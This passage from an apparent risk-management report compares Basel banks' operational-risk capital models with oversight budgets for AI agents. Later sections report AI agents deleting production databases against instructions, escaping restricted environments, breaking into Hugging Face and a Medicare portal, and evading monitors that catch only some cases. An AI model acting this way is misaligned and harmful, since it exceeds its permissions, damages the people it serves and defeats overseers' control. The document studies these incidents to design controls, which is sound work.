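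Agents' losses may also not have the same shape. McLemore and Mihov point out that automated systems work so quickly that a small error can become a catastrophe before anyone corrects it. A clerk who repeats a wrong payment every five minutes makes about 100 of them in an eight-hour day, while an agent that sends one every second makes 28,800. At $50 each, the clerk loses about $5,000 and the agent $1.4 million. Speed can turn a routine class A error into a loss as large as a severe class B one, unless a hard limit caps the number or total value of payments.

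Agents also differ from bank staff in that identical copies may well make the same mistake on the same day, which clerks in different branches rarely do. The Basel Committee found that allowing for dependence between losses raised the typical bank's required capital by only 8.3% compared with assuming full independence. In the earlier example of a shared fault that causes 100 class B errors once a decade, dependence more than doubled the 1-in-1,000-year loss, so an organisation that copied the banks' adjustment would prepare for far too small a loss.

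New model releases also break the assumption, discussed earlier, that the process producing the losses stays the same. Brown and Ly (2023), in *Estimating the correlation between operational risk loss categories over different time horizons*, list another assumption common in bank models, that the number of losses is independent of their size. That assumption fails if a release makes errors both more common and larger, for instance because the organisation gives the new model more authority at the same time. If part of the extra loss at AI-intensive banks came from introducing new systems, frequent releases might also restart the introductory period before it ends.

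Some of what an organisation learns about one release may still apply to the next, since payment limits and permissions often stay the same. It can also measure a new model's routine errors quickly, because the fleet in the running example makes about 27 class A errors a day. But the fleet makes only about ten class B errors a year, so if a new model is released every three months, the organisation will see two or three class B errors from each one.

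## How Basel's operational-risk models were adopted and then withdrawn

From the mid-2000s, supervisors let large banks use tail estimates like those in the previous section to set their capital, which is money from shareholders and past profits that can absorb losses because the bank doesn't have to repay it. A bank could model its own 1-in-1,000-year operational loss and hold that much capital. The Basel Committee proposed withdrawing these models in 2016 and replaced them with a simple formula in 2017. The episode is a large practical test of whether an organisation can use a model of its rare, extreme losses to decide how much protection it needs.

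### Basel II's three options

Basel II, published in 2004, offered banks three ways to set capital for operational risk. *Loss Distribution Approach for Operational Risk Capital Modelling under Basel II* (Shevchenko and Peters, 2013) gives the formula for each. Under the Basic Indicator Approach, a bank held capital equal to 15% of its average gross income over the previous three years, leaving out any year with negative income. The Standardised Approach applied a separate percentage to each of eight business lines, from 12% for retail banking to 18% for trading. The advanced measurement approach (AMA) let a bank use its own statistical model if its supervisor approved.

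The two simple options used a bank's income instead of its losses, and income turned out to be a poor substitute. The Basel Committee found in 2014 that capital under these options had stayed level or fallen, although operational losses had become more frequent and more severe during and after the financial crisis (quoted in Peters, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2016, *Should the advanced measurement approach be replaced with the standardized measurement approach*).

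The AMA had stricter requirements. Capital had to cover a year's total losses at the 99.9% level, which the bank would exceed about once in 1,000 years. The model had to use four kinds of information: the bank's own losses, other banks' losses, expert scenarios, and indicators of how well the bank's controls were working. A bank needed at least five years of its own loss data, or three when it first adopted the approach. Insurance could reduce the required capital by at most 20%.

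Supervisors meant the Advanced Measurement Approach (AMA) to reward banks for managing risk well. Shevchenko and Peters note that banks could expect it to require less capital than the Standardised Approach, although some regulators capped the reduction, for instance at 25%. In the United States, however, regulators made the AMA compulsory for the largest banks, as Ames, Schuermann and Scott explain in *Bank Capital for Operational Risk* (2015).

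### The loss distribution approach

Basel II did not prescribe a model, but most AMA banks chose the loss distribution approach, which insurers already used.

1. The bank sorts its losses into up to 56 cells, one for each combination of business line and type of event, such as external fraud in retail banking.
2. For each cell, the bank fits a distribution to the number of losses in a year. This is usually a Poisson distribution, which needs only the average number.
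3. It fits a second distribution, such as a lognormal or generalized Pareto, to the size of the losses.
4. A computer simulates many years. For each year it draws a number of losses from the first distribution and a size for each loss from the second, then adds up the sizes.
5. The bank reads off the 99.9% quantile of the simulated totals. In a million simulated years, this is the total that only 1,000 of the years exceed.
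6. The bank adds up the figures for all its cells. It can use a smaller total if its supervisor accepts its model of how losses in different cells are related.

The running example has two cells. Class A has 9,900 errors at $50 each, so its yearly total is stable and its 99.9% quantile is about $510,000, 3% above the average. The class B quantile is about $22.1 million, including the average cost of the year's other errors. The required capital would be the sum, about $22.6 million, and class B would account for 98% of it despite making up 0.1% of the errors.

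The result depends far more on the severity distribution than on the frequency distribution, as Opdyke (2014) emphasises in *Estimating Operational Risk Capital with Greater Accuracy, Precision, and Robustness*. After five years, the organisation would know the average number of class B errors to within about 28%, with 95% confidence. Misjudging that average by 28% would change the estimated 1-in-1,000-year loss by about a quarter. The uncertainty remaining in the tail index after the same five years would change it by a factor of about 100.

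Shevchenko and Peters warn that when tails are very heavy, the true total can exceed the sum of the cells' losses, even though adding them up assumes that every cell has its worst year at the same time. If the organisation had two independent cells, each identical to class B but with a tail index α of 0.8, each would have a 1-in-1,000-year loss of $1 billion. The sum would be $2 billion, but the correct combined figure is about $2.4 billion. At α = 1.2 the sum is cautious, at $43 million compared with a correct figure of about $38 million.

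### Outside losses and expert scenarios

A single bank's records contain few very large losses, so banks also used loss data from elsewhere. Many joined ORX, a consortium whose members report every operational loss above €20,000. When Ames and colleagues wrote, it had 65 members in 20 countries and a database of about 350,000 losses. ORX removes the name of the bank and any account of what happened, leaving only the region, the business line and the type of event.

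This made it hard for a bank to show that another bank's loss was irrelevant. Ames and colleagues cite the fines for rigging LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate. A bank that had no part in setting the rate could still have to hold more capital because its model included those fines. The German bank Commerzbank reported a lower capital ratio partly because of new losses in external databases, according to GlobalCapital's *The madness of operational risk*.

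In the running example, a single outside loss can strongly affect the result. Suppose the organisation has recorded 50 class B losses, which give a Hill estimate of 1.2 for α. If it adds one $20 million loss from another company, the estimate falls to 1.04 and the 1-in-1,000-year loss rises from $21.5 million to about $73 million, even though the organisation's own agents have not changed.

Banks used expert scenarios to account for losses that nobody had yet recorded. Managers and risk specialists met to discuss what could go wrong and estimated how likely it was. Shevchenko and Peters report that experts understand the question best when they are asked how often a loss above a given size might occur. Ames and colleagues found the meetings valuable apart from the estimates, because they often led to ideas for better controls.

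Supervisors had reason to distrust banks' scenarios, since a bank could lower its own capital requirement by making them milder. US regulators generally let scenarios and indicators of control quality increase required capital but not reduce it. European regulators gave more weight to expert judgement. Ames and colleagues argue that the US policy removed much of the AMA's intended reward for better controls. After a large loss, a bank would typically fix the weakness, but its capital requirement would still rise because the loss was now in its model's data.

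### Estimating a 1,000-year loss from 15 years of data

Most banks had no more than 10 or 15 years of loss data, so they had to extrapolate far beyond it to estimate a 1-in-1,000-year loss. Shevchenko and Peters calculated how many losses a bank would need to estimate the 99.9% quantile from its records without fitting a curve. For a lognormal distribution with a fairly heavy tail, estimating the quantile for individual losses to within 10% takes about 141,000 losses. With 1,000 losses, the margin of error is larger than the quantile itself.

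The rules required banks to estimate the 99.9% quantile of the yearly total, which is harder still. At ten losses a year, the same rate as class B, a direct estimate would need about a million losses, or 100,000 years of records. Outliers can also easily distort direct estimates. *Robust Estimation of Operational Risk* (2010) points out that with 5,000 losses, five outliers are enough to make the estimated 99.9% quantile meaningless, because they make up the entire top 0.1%.

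Banks therefore had to rely on fitted curves, and very different curves often fitted the same data about equally well. Ames and colleagues illustrate this with disguised data from one cell at a US bank. They fitted only the lognormal distribution, which has two parameters, and found that many pairs of parameter values matched the recorded losses almost equally well, including pairs that implied required capital of $500 million, $1 billion and $5 billion. Choosing among different distributions adds further disagreement to the estimates.

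Opdyke measured the error by simulation, so that estimates could be compared with a known answer. In one example, the correct capital was $391 million. Across 1,000 simulated sets of losses, estimates from the loss distribution approach averaged $640 million, with a standard deviation of more than $834 million. The simulated losses were independent and came from one unchanging distribution, so estimates from real data would probably be worse.

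The average estimate was too high because overestimating the weight of the tail raises the result by more than underestimating it lowers it. In the running example, the correct shape parameter ξ is about 0.83 and the correct 1-in-1,000-year loss is $21.5 million. With about 17 recorded losses, a typical error in ξ is 0.2. An estimate of ξ that is 0.2 too high gives a loss of $136 million, and one that is 0.2 too low gives $3.4 million. The average of the two is about $70 million, more than three times the correct figure.

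Opdyke's reasoning implies that the median capital estimate is roughly correct even though the average is too high. In a group of identical banks, about half would therefore hold too little capital, while a few would hold several times what they needed. Opdyke, who worked at GE Capital, a firm subject to the AMA, proposed a correction that removes most of the upward bias and some of the scatter. The correction would help regulators who care about the average across many banks, but a single bank's estimate would still be very uncertain.

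Industry specialists had reached similar conclusions years earlier. Cope, Mignola and colleagues examined whether banks could meet the 99.9% standard with the available data in *Challenges and pitfalls in measuring operational risk from loss data* (2009), and found many of the problems "insurmountable". Mignola, who also chaired ORX, argued at a London conference that the standard was fundamentally flawed, according to Central Banking's *Basel's '99.9% standard' for op risk is unreliable, says ORX chief*.

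### Room to choose a favourable model

The data could not settle the question, so a bank's required capital depended partly on its modelling decisions. The bank had to choose a distribution, a threshold above which to fit the tail, a way to group losses into cells, and an assumption about how strongly losses in different cells moved together. Ames and colleagues note that the same large loss may barely affect the result in one cell and increase it enormously in another, and the right cell can be unclear. They ask, for example, whether rigging LIBOR was internal fraud or a bad business practice.

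In earlier work, estimates of operational-risk capital differed about tenfold. For comparison, when the Basel Committee asked 15 banks to calculate capital for identical trading portfolios, the highest answers were two to three times the lowest. Trading risk is much easier to measure because banks have daily prices.

A bank that preferred a lower figure could often find a respectable model that produced one. Supervisors had to approve the model, but they faced the same lack of data. Honest modellers could have disagreed just as widely, so the spread in figures alone does not prove that banks exploited this freedom. US regulators responded by tying models closely to recorded losses and discouraging expert adjustments. According to Ames and colleagues, this made the models more sensitive to each new loss.

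The models' results differed sharply between countries. At 16 large European, Australian and Canadian banks, operational risk rose from an average of 9% of total risk-weighted assets in 2008 to 13% in 2012. At eight large US banks in 2014, the median was 24%. Ames and colleagues thought the gap was more likely due to conservative US models than to US banks really having twice the operational risk.

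### Legal losses after 2008

The years after the financial crisis brought losses that earlier records gave little reason to expect. Ames and colleagues report that US regulators imposed $31.3 billion in fines and penalties on financial institutions in 2012, $43.4 billion in 2013 and $61.7 billion in 2014. For comparison, losses in the Basel Committee's 2008 exercise totaled €59.6 billion.

Many of these losses came from the large numbers of legal claims that followed poor checks on mortgage applicants before the crisis. This shared cause violated the standard model's assumptions that losses are independent of each other and that their size is independent of their number. The poor checks had been widespread for years before they showed up in the loss data. Peters and colleagues note that banks settled most of the lawsuits from 2007 and 2008 only in 2012 or 2013. Banks also tended to set money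 aside only shortly before a settlement, so that their opponents would not learn how much they were prepared to pay.

More data of the same kind would not have solved this problem. In 2006, a bank could have seen from its lending standards that many borrowers could not repay, but its record of past operational losses would not have shown this. Likewise, an organisation whose agents are exposing customers' data may have no recorded loss until it is sued.

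### The 2016 proposal and the 2017 standard

In March 2016 the Basel Committee (2016) proposed removing the AMA from its rules. It described modelling operational risk to set capital requirements as "unduly complex" and concluded that the AMA had produced excessive variation between banks and too little capital at some of them. The full proposal, *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* (2016), added that the wide range of modelling practices made banks hard to compare and had eroded confidence in their reported capital ratios.

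The committee adopted a revised version of the proposal in December 2017. The 2017 standard replaces all three Basel II options with one formula:

capital = BIC × ILM

The business indicator component (BIC) measures the size of the bank. It is calculated from the business indicator, a three-year average of interest, fee and trading items from the bank's accounts. A trading loss counts the same as a profit of equal size, so a bad year in trading does not make the bank look safer. BIC is 12% of the first €1 billion of the indicator, 15% of the amount between €1 billion and €30 billion, and 18% of anything above that.

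ILM is the internal loss multiplier, which adjusts for the bank's own history:

ILM = ln(e − 1 + (LC/BIC)^0.8)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, e is about 2.718, and LC, the loss component, is 15 times the bank's average annual operational losses over the past ten years. If LC equals BIC, the multiplier is 1. The multiplier is also 1 for banks with a business indicator of €1 billion or less, unless their national supervisor decides otherwise, and a supervisor can set it to 1 for every bank in its country.

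The table shows the result for a bank with a business indicator of €10 billion, which gives a BIC of €1.47 billion.

| Average annual losses over ten years | Multiplier | Capital |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.54 | €0.80 billion |
| €98 million | 1.00 | €1.47 billion |
| €198 million (one extra loss of €1 billion) | 1.25 | €1.83 billion |
| €980 million | 2.08 | €3.06 billion |

The formula is deliberately insensitive to extreme losses. A €1 billion loss raises this bank's capital requirement by about 25% for ten years, whereas a single loss could more than triple the modelled figure in the running example. Unlike the earlier models, the formula does not estimate a 1-in-1,000-year loss or any other quantile.

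The committee's 2016 proposal gave large losses extra weight, but the final 2017 standard removed that weighting. As Peters and colleagues set out, the proposal multiplied the annual average of losses up to €10 million by 7, of losses between €10 million and €100 million by 14, and of losses above €100 million by 19. The final standard multiplies all of them by 15, so a thousand losses of €1 million count the same as one loss of €1 billion, although the two records suggest very different tails.

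### The case against the replacement

Most of the published criticism concerns the 2016 proposal. Peters and colleagues simulated 1,000 years of losses at banks whose size and risks never changed. Each bank had about 1,000 losses a year, 1% of them from a heavy-tailed distribution. The required capital could more than double from one year to the next by chance alone. With heavier tails, it sometimes reached three or four times its long-term average.

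Mignola, Ugoccioni and Cope (2016), in *Comments on the BCBS proposal for a New Standardized Approach*, objected that the formula was not sensitive enough to risk. Two banks of the same size could differ in capital by at most 50%, even if their 1-in-1,000-year losses differed by a factor of more than 30. The proposed capital covered only about a 1-in-100-year loss for some simulated banks, but a loss rarer than one in a million years for others.

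Both criticisms can be right, even though one group found the formula too sensitive to losses and the other found it not sensitive enough. When losses are heavy-tailed, one enormous loss can raise a bank's capital requirement for ten years, while an equally risky bank that has been lucky so far faces no increase, so the formula responds more to luck than to risk.

The 2017 standard is somewhat more stable than the proposal and even less sensitive to risk. Doubling a bank's loss component can raise its capital requirement by at most about 26% under the final formula, compared with 33% under the proposal.

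Mignola and two colleagues also compared the proposal with a simple internal model and found that the internal model's results varied less. However, they fitted a lognormal distribution to losses they had generated from a lognormal distribution, so the internal model had the right shape. Real banks don't know the right shape, and the earlier examples suggest that this is much of the difficulty. All three worked at banks that would have to follow the new rule, but they accepted that no bank has enough data to estimate a 1-in-1,000-year loss precisely. They thought the committee should have kept the models and lowered the standard to something banks could measure.

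Peters and colleagues' most persuasive objection is that the proposed capital requirements would give banks little incentive to fix weaknesses. If two similar banks discovered the same weakness, and one spent heavily to fix it while the other did nothing, both would have similar requirements for years. Peters and colleagues add that the formula uses only one of the AMA's four kinds of information, the bank's own past losses, and omits anything forward-looking. They also warn that a bank can lower its requirement by failing to report losses, splitting them up or recording them under another type of risk.

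Ames and colleagues had suggested a compromise before the withdrawal. Regulators could use data from every bank to set the shape of the tail for each type of loss, and let each bank estimate only the scale. They could also ask for a less extreme quantile, such as 95%, and multiply it by a fixed number. With five years of class B losses, the 95% range for a 1-in-20-year loss spans a factor of about 14, compared with about 100 for a 1-in-1,000-year loss. But the correct multiplier from the smaller loss to the larger is 26 at α = 1.2 and 133 at α = 0.8. Using a fixed multiplier would make banks comparable and the assumption about the tail explicit, but it would not make that assumption more certain.

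### Whether past losses predict future ones

The main argument for keeping some loss history in the formula comes from Curti and Migueis, who studied US banks. They found that past operational losses helped predict future ones for every type of event, even after controlling for many other bank characteristics. They argue that past losses reflect things that are hard to measure directly, such as the quality of a bank's controls and its appetite for risk.

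This is good evidence that a bank with high losses is likely to have high losses again, but weaker evidence about the 1-in-1,000-year loss, which no bank's record is long enough to test. A formula that uses average losses can therefore improve the estimate of ordinary losses without much improving the estimate of ruinous ones.

### The rules in 2026

Several major jurisdictions have chosen to ignore loss history. The European Union has applied the new standard to operational risk since January 2025, and the United Kingdom is due to follow in January 2027. Both fix the multiplier at 1, so capital depends only on the business indicator.

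The United States has taken longer. Its three federal banking agencies first proposed rules in July 2023 and met strong opposition. They issued a second full proposal on 19 March 2026 (Simpson Thacher, *Basel III Endgame Evolution*, 2026). This proposal would remove internal models for both credit and operational risk (RegAlert, *Regulatory Capital Rule*, 2026). Risk-weighted assets for operational risk would be 12.5 times the business indicator component. The factor of 12.5 is the inverse of the basic 8% minimum capital ratio, and it converts capital into risk-weighted assets. The formula has no loss multiplier, so a bank's past losses would not affect the result.

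The new approach would apply to banks in Categories I and II, the two groups with the strictest requirements (Debevoise, 2026). Banks in Categories III and IV could stay out of it, which would let some foreign banks avoid the operational-risk charge on their US business (Clancy, 2026, *Foreign banks can swerve US Basel op risk capital charges*). As of May, the proposal had no deadline for banks to comply (Bautzer and Wilkes, 2026, *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*). It was still a proposal in late July, when the R Street Institute published *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026). The AMA remains in the US rulebook until a final rule takes effect.

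Fixing the multiplier at 1 prevents a large loss from destabilising a bank's capital requirement. But it also strengthens the objection about incentives, because a bank cannot reduce the requirement by improving its controls or its loss record.

### What carries over to oversight budgets

An organisation with AI agents should not set its oversight budget from a single estimate of a 1-in-1,000-year loss. Banks had more data, more statisticians and outside supervision, and their estimates still varied too much to be useful. When the organisation instead tests its plans against several values of α, someone other than the team running the agents should choose those values, since that team has the same motive as a bank to prefer a thin tail.

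The committee's solution is much harder to copy for oversight, because capital can absorb a loss from any cause, while oversight works only against the harm it targets. A bank that holds €2 billion can use it for a fraud, a fine or a flood, so a crude formula can work if the total is large enough. But someone who reviews payments will not stop an agent from deleting a database. A formula based on size could set a minimum total budget, but it would divide the money badly. If the organisation in the running example divided $100,000 in proportion to each class's number of actions, class B would get $1,000, enough to review 500 of its 10,000 actions. At 50% detection, the whole budget would prevent about $27,000 of expected loss. Spending $20,000 on class B alone would prevent $300,000 of expected loss.

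Oversight also changes the losses themselves, which capital does not. An organisation choosing controls mainly needs to know which control reduces the loss more, which is often easier than estimating how large the loss could be, as a bank must do to choose its capital. For example, the $1 million hard limit on class B actions greatly reduces the 1-in-1,000-year loss whether α is 1.2 or 0.8, so the organisation can be confident that the limit is worth considering without knowing which value is right.

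An organisation may still want reserves for losses that its controls don't prevent, and their size should depend on those controls. Suppose it holds enough to cover a 1-in-1,000-year class B loss, and money held in reserve costs 10% a year. Without oversight, it needs a $21.5 million reserve, which costs $2.15 million a year, more than three times the expected loss. One round of review costs $20,000 and reduces the necessary reserve to $12.1 million, which saves about $940,000 a year on top of the losses it prevents. If a rule set the reserve by the number of agents, review would not lower it, and managers would have less reason to pay for review.

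Other companies' losses are more useful for choosing controls than for calculating capital. A bank that added another bank's fine to its model got a higher capital figure but learned little about how to prevent a similar loss. An organisation that learns that another company's agent deleted its backups can check the same day whether its own agents have permission to delete backups. It can only do this if it knows what happened, and ORX removed that information from its records.

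An organisation should be careful about penalising teams for the errors they record. Past errors are worth tracking because they may reveal weak controls, but a team that loses money or authority for each recorded error has a reason to report fewer. Class B has about ten errors a year, so hiding two or three would remove a large part of the evidence.

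## What logs and incidents show about agents' actions

Bank records can suggest a range for the tail index, but checking whether that range applies to AI agents requires evidence about agents. This evidence comes from AI companies' logs of what their models do and from public reports of incidents. The logs cover millions of actions but very few serious losses. Public reports do describe serious losses, but they rarely include the number of harmless actions the same agents took.

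### Irreversible actions and human involvement

In Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent use, a Claude model classified 0.8% of tool calls (about 8,000) as irreversible, close to the 1% assumed in the running example. A tool call is one request by a model to use a tool, such as to run a command or send an email. The study used a random sample of 998,481 calls from customer traffic on Anthropic's public API. The Claude model read each call with its context and rated its reversibility, whether a person was involved, and its risk on a scale from 1 to 10. It also classified 80% of the calls as coming from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% as having a person involved in some way.

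A model classified 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, as having human involvement, compared with 67% on complex tasks, such as writing a compiler. These figures are probably too high. Anthropic's staff checked the classifications and found that those of no human involvement were nearly always right, but that the model sometimes labeled calls as having involvement when there was none. A person can also take part in a conversation without checking the agent's action.

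The 0.8%, by contrast, may be too low for planning an oversight budget. Many tool calls only read or search, so they don't count as actions in the sense used here. If half the sampled calls were like this, 1.6% of the rest would be irreversible. Software engineering made up nearly half the sample, and long coding sessions count for more because every small edit is a separate call. A company whose agents mostly send payments or messages would probably have a much larger share of irreversible calls. However, some of the riskiest calls in the sample probably had no real effect. Anthropic can't tell whether a trade its model orders goes through, and it believes many apparent data thefts were tests.

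The study reveals little about the most dangerous actions, because Anthropic published average scores for groups of similar calls and left out any group with too few calls or customers. If only one customer had an agent that could transfer $1 billion, that agent would probably not appear in the results.

A small share of calls can also affect a large share of tasks. If each call had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, 55% of tasks with 100 calls would include at least one irreversible call. The true figure is probably lower, because irreversible calls are likely to cluster in certain tasks. Anthropic couldn't measure the true figure because it had no reliable way to group its customers' calls by task.

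People have probably become less involved since Anthropic collected this sample in late 2025 and early 2026. Even then, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, gave it more freedom as they gained experience. New users let it act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, and after 750 sessions users did so more than 40% of the time. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and intervening when necessary. That can work for a 40-minute task, but a deletion that takes a few seconds is over before anyone can interrupt it.

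Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by mid-2026 a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission checks. In August the company began making an automated check, called auto mode, the default in place of human approval.

### Five months without a top-level alert

OpenAI monitored its own employees' coding agents for five months and published the results in March 2026. According to IT Brief UK, the monitoring covered tens of millions of trajectories, each a record of an agent's steps on one task. About 1,000 conversations triggered a moderate alert, many because employees were trying to provoke misbehaviour. No real conversation triggered the highest-level alert.

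That level measures how worrying the agent's behaviour is rather than how much it costs. OpenAI reserved it for rare and serious misalignment, such as a model scheming coherently against its users. Deleting a database through an honest misunderstanding might never be rated that high, even if it cost millions of dollars.

The monitor may also have missed some cases. It flagged every case that employees had reported separately, but that is weak evidence if they reported only a few. If employees had reported ten, a monitor that missed a quarter of such cases would still have had about a 6% chance of catching them all. Employees also tend to notice conspicuous misbehaviour, which is probably easier for a monitor to catch too.

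Five months without an event is weak evidence of safety, even with a perfect monitor. At 95% confidence, the true rate could still be as high as about seven events a year. In the running example, a class B loss above $1 million happens about once in 25 years, so 98% of five-month logs would contain no such loss.

Serious events followed within months, although in other settings. In July 2026, as DW reported, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment with limited internet access and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to ORX News' *OpenAI agent autonomously conducts cyberattack at tech firm in testing*, Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI confirmed five days later that its own agent was responsible. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking ability, so the incident is consistent with the March figures for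 ordinary coding, but it shows that those figures are a poor guide to what the same company's models might do elsewhere.

A new model can also make an old log less relevant. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model in limited internal use that could work on its own for very long periods. OpenAI suspended access to it after it misbehaved in ways that the company's existing tests had not caught. In one case, employees had told the model to post its results only on an internal messaging system, but it spent an hour finding a weakness in its restricted environment and then posted them on a public website. Earlier models had given up when they met the same restriction.

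### Severity scores for flagged sessions

Anthropic has tried to grade the harm directly. It took Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, including only those from users who had agreed to share their data. A model then graded each session on two scales from 0 to 10.

One scale measured severity. A 0 was a fully reversible change to the user's own workspace, such as overwriting a scratch file. A 7 was damage to a live system, such as deleting rows from a production database, and a 10 was irreversible harm to a whole company, such as leaking all its source code. The other scale measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action, so that Anthropic could separate the agent's mistakes from harm the user had requested.

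Of the flagged sessions in which users approved actions themselves, 6.3% contained an unrequested harmful action with a severity of 7 or more, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode also had a lower rate at every other severity level that Anthropic tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, and the shares of all sessions could be far smaller. The comparison also depends on how often each kind of session gets flagged. Suppose there are 10,000 manual sessions and 10,000 automatic ones, with 24 serious cases in each group, and the safety systems flag all 48. If they flag 381 manual sessions in total and 1,000 automatic ones, the serious shares are 6.3% and 2.4%, although the two modes are equally safe. Users also chose which mode to work in, so the two groups may have been doing different tasks. Anthropic published the comparison to support its decision to make auto mode the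 default. Its separate test of human reviewers, who missed most dangerous commands, makes a real difference in safety more plausible.

A severity score can't replace a loss in dollars. Deleting rows from a production database scores 7 whether the rows are worth $500 or $5 million. The scale also stops at 10, so a leak that embarrasses a two-person company can get the same score as one that ruins a bank. The cap therefore hides the differences among the largest losses that make a tail heavy.

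It is also unclear how much worse each additional point is. If a 7 means a loss of $10,000, a 10 could mean $80,000 (if each point doubles the loss) or $10 million (if each point multiplies it by ten). The same scores could therefore describe a fairly thin tail or a very heavy one. An organisation that wants to use such scores in a budget should take a sample of sessions at each score and estimate the average and spread of their dollar losses.

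### Five incidents

**Knight Capital, 2012.** This case predates language models, but it shows how quickly automated actions can cause a loss. The trading firm's $440 million loss, described earlier, grew by nearly $10 million a minute. It built up over many orders, so someone reviewing a single order might have seen nothing wrong. A limit on the firm's total exposure, with an automatic halt, could have contained the damage before anyone understood the fault.

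In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a customer's production database during a code freeze, when the customer had told it to change nothing. The customer later recovered the data. Such a deletion can finish before a user has time to react, and the freeze was only an instruction, which the agent was able to disobey. The same mistake would have done no damage if the agent's account had lacked permission to change the production database.

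OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* records a similar failure in April 2026 at PocketOS, a company that makes rental management software. The agent misinterpreted a routine task and deleted the database and its backups, which caused a 30-hour outage. The entry, an AI-generated summary, also lists significant data loss, but *Cruce de cables* (Wicho, 2026) describes what appears to be the same case and calls the loss temporary. Backups that the agent had no permission to delete would have made recovery much easier.

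Early on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents released to parliament. The agent was an internal one without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health body, then turned to the portal and gained access within about an hour. It read parts of internal program files and settings and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records or personal information.

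Discovery took far longer than the breach. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, 54 days after the breach, following a review of billions of past test and training runs. The company emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, and the agency confirmed the weakness five days later. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) quotes Ax Sharma of Manifold Security, who concluded that other organisations should assume they would miss such behaviour without monitoring that runs alongside the agent.

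Monitoring could have shortened the delay by weeks, but preventing the breach would have required a response within an hour. Restricting the agent to a list of approved websites would have been more reliable but would have made its research less useful. There is no published figure for the loss. The Australian government, which set up a taskforce and a rapid review, bore much of the cost.

In October 2026, attackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, partly by hijacking one of its internal AI tools. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the company's incident report. In June, an engineer downloaded a developer tool that the attackers had tampered with. In September, another engineer, who was job-hunting, installed malware that the attackers had disguised as a coding test. On 20 October, they used that engineer's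 computer and the AI tool to take control of the systems of two developers who worked on Binance's wallets. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that authorises transfers.

The attackers emptied the first five wallets within four minutes. Withdrawals continued for nearly four hours, according to Radar Digital's *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* (2026). CNA's *Gone in 20 minutes* (2026), published the day after the theft, gives a much shorter duration, but the longer figure is probably more reliable because it appeared after Binance's own report. By 3 November, Binance and others had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion, or 45% of the total.

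Sources disagree about how much the AI tool contributed to the Binance hack. *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding* (Landymore, 2026) presents AI-assisted programming as central to the hack. Ori Segal, who runs a security company, told The Jerusalem Post (*Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*) that the use of the victim's own AI tool was new but that no other step required a model. The causes Segal listed included ordinary failures such as reused credentials and an overly broad deployment permission.

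The dispute is partly about whether the attackers could have reached the two developers' systems without the AI tool. If so, the tool only saved them time, but otherwise the theft might have failed without it. Either way, a narrower deployment permission would have made the theft harder, and an hourly limit on how much the service could release would have capped the loss however they got in.

### What the incidents can show about the tail

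We can't estimate a tail index for agents' errors from these five cases. Only the Knight Capital and Binance cases have published dollar losses. Knight Capital's software was not an AI agent, and the Binance loss was a theft by people who used an AI tool in the process.

Counting the Binance theft would greatly change the estimates. In the earlier example, adding an outside loss of $20 million to 50 class B losses lowered the estimate of α from 1.2 to 1.04. A loss of $6.3 billion would lower it to 0.93, which implies an infinite mean, and raise the 1-in-1,000-year loss from $21.5 million to about $200 million. A judgement about the cause of one theft at another company would then affect the results more than five years of the organisation's own records. The theft would also be irrelevant to an organisation whose agents cannot reach billions of dollars.

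Publicity distorts the evidence further. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that a coding agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. An agent that gradually filled a sales database with slightly wrong prices could cost more but would be much less likely to make the news.

If larger losses are more likely to become public, published losses will look more heavy-tailed than losses overall. Suppose the chance that a loss becomes public is proportional to its size raised to the power b. If all losses have a tail index of α, published losses have a tail index of α − b, up to the size at which every loss becomes public. For example, if a loss 100 times larger is ten times as likely to become public, b is 0.5. A true index of 1.2 would then appear as 0.7, and an analyst would wrongly conclude that the mean was infinite.

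Unreported losses can also bias the data in the other direction. A company that loses $20 million without harming any customers may have no duty to disclose the loss and good reason not to. If companies hide more of their large losses than their small ones, the tail of the published losses looks thinner than it is. An analyst who doesn't know which bias is stronger can't correct for either.

The first reports of an incident may also misstate the size of the loss. They can overstate it, for example by counting data that the victim later recovers, or understate it by leaving out things like lost customers and staff time. An organisation that collects reports of outside incidents should therefore keep updating its figures for months.

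Incidents are much better evidence of what is possible. After PocketOS, an organisation can't dismiss the deletion of a database and its backups as theoretical, and it can check whether its own agents have the same permission. The incidents also suggest how fast a control must work. An approval request before a deletion can prevent it, but an alert that takes a minute to reach someone would come too late to stop a deletion that takes nine seconds. After an incident, it is easy to name a restriction that would have prevented it, but the incident doesn't show how much useful work that restriction would block at the many organisations where nothing went wrong.

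Blocked actions could provide better evidence about severity, because they are more common than disasters and don't depend on press coverage. Anthropic describes an agent that tried to stop processes across roughly 2,000 units of its computing system and delete resources that hundreds of processors were using to train models. An automated check blocked it. Anthropic could estimate the damage that action would have done, and any organisation could do the same for each serious action it blocks. The record would still omit harmful actions that the checks missed.

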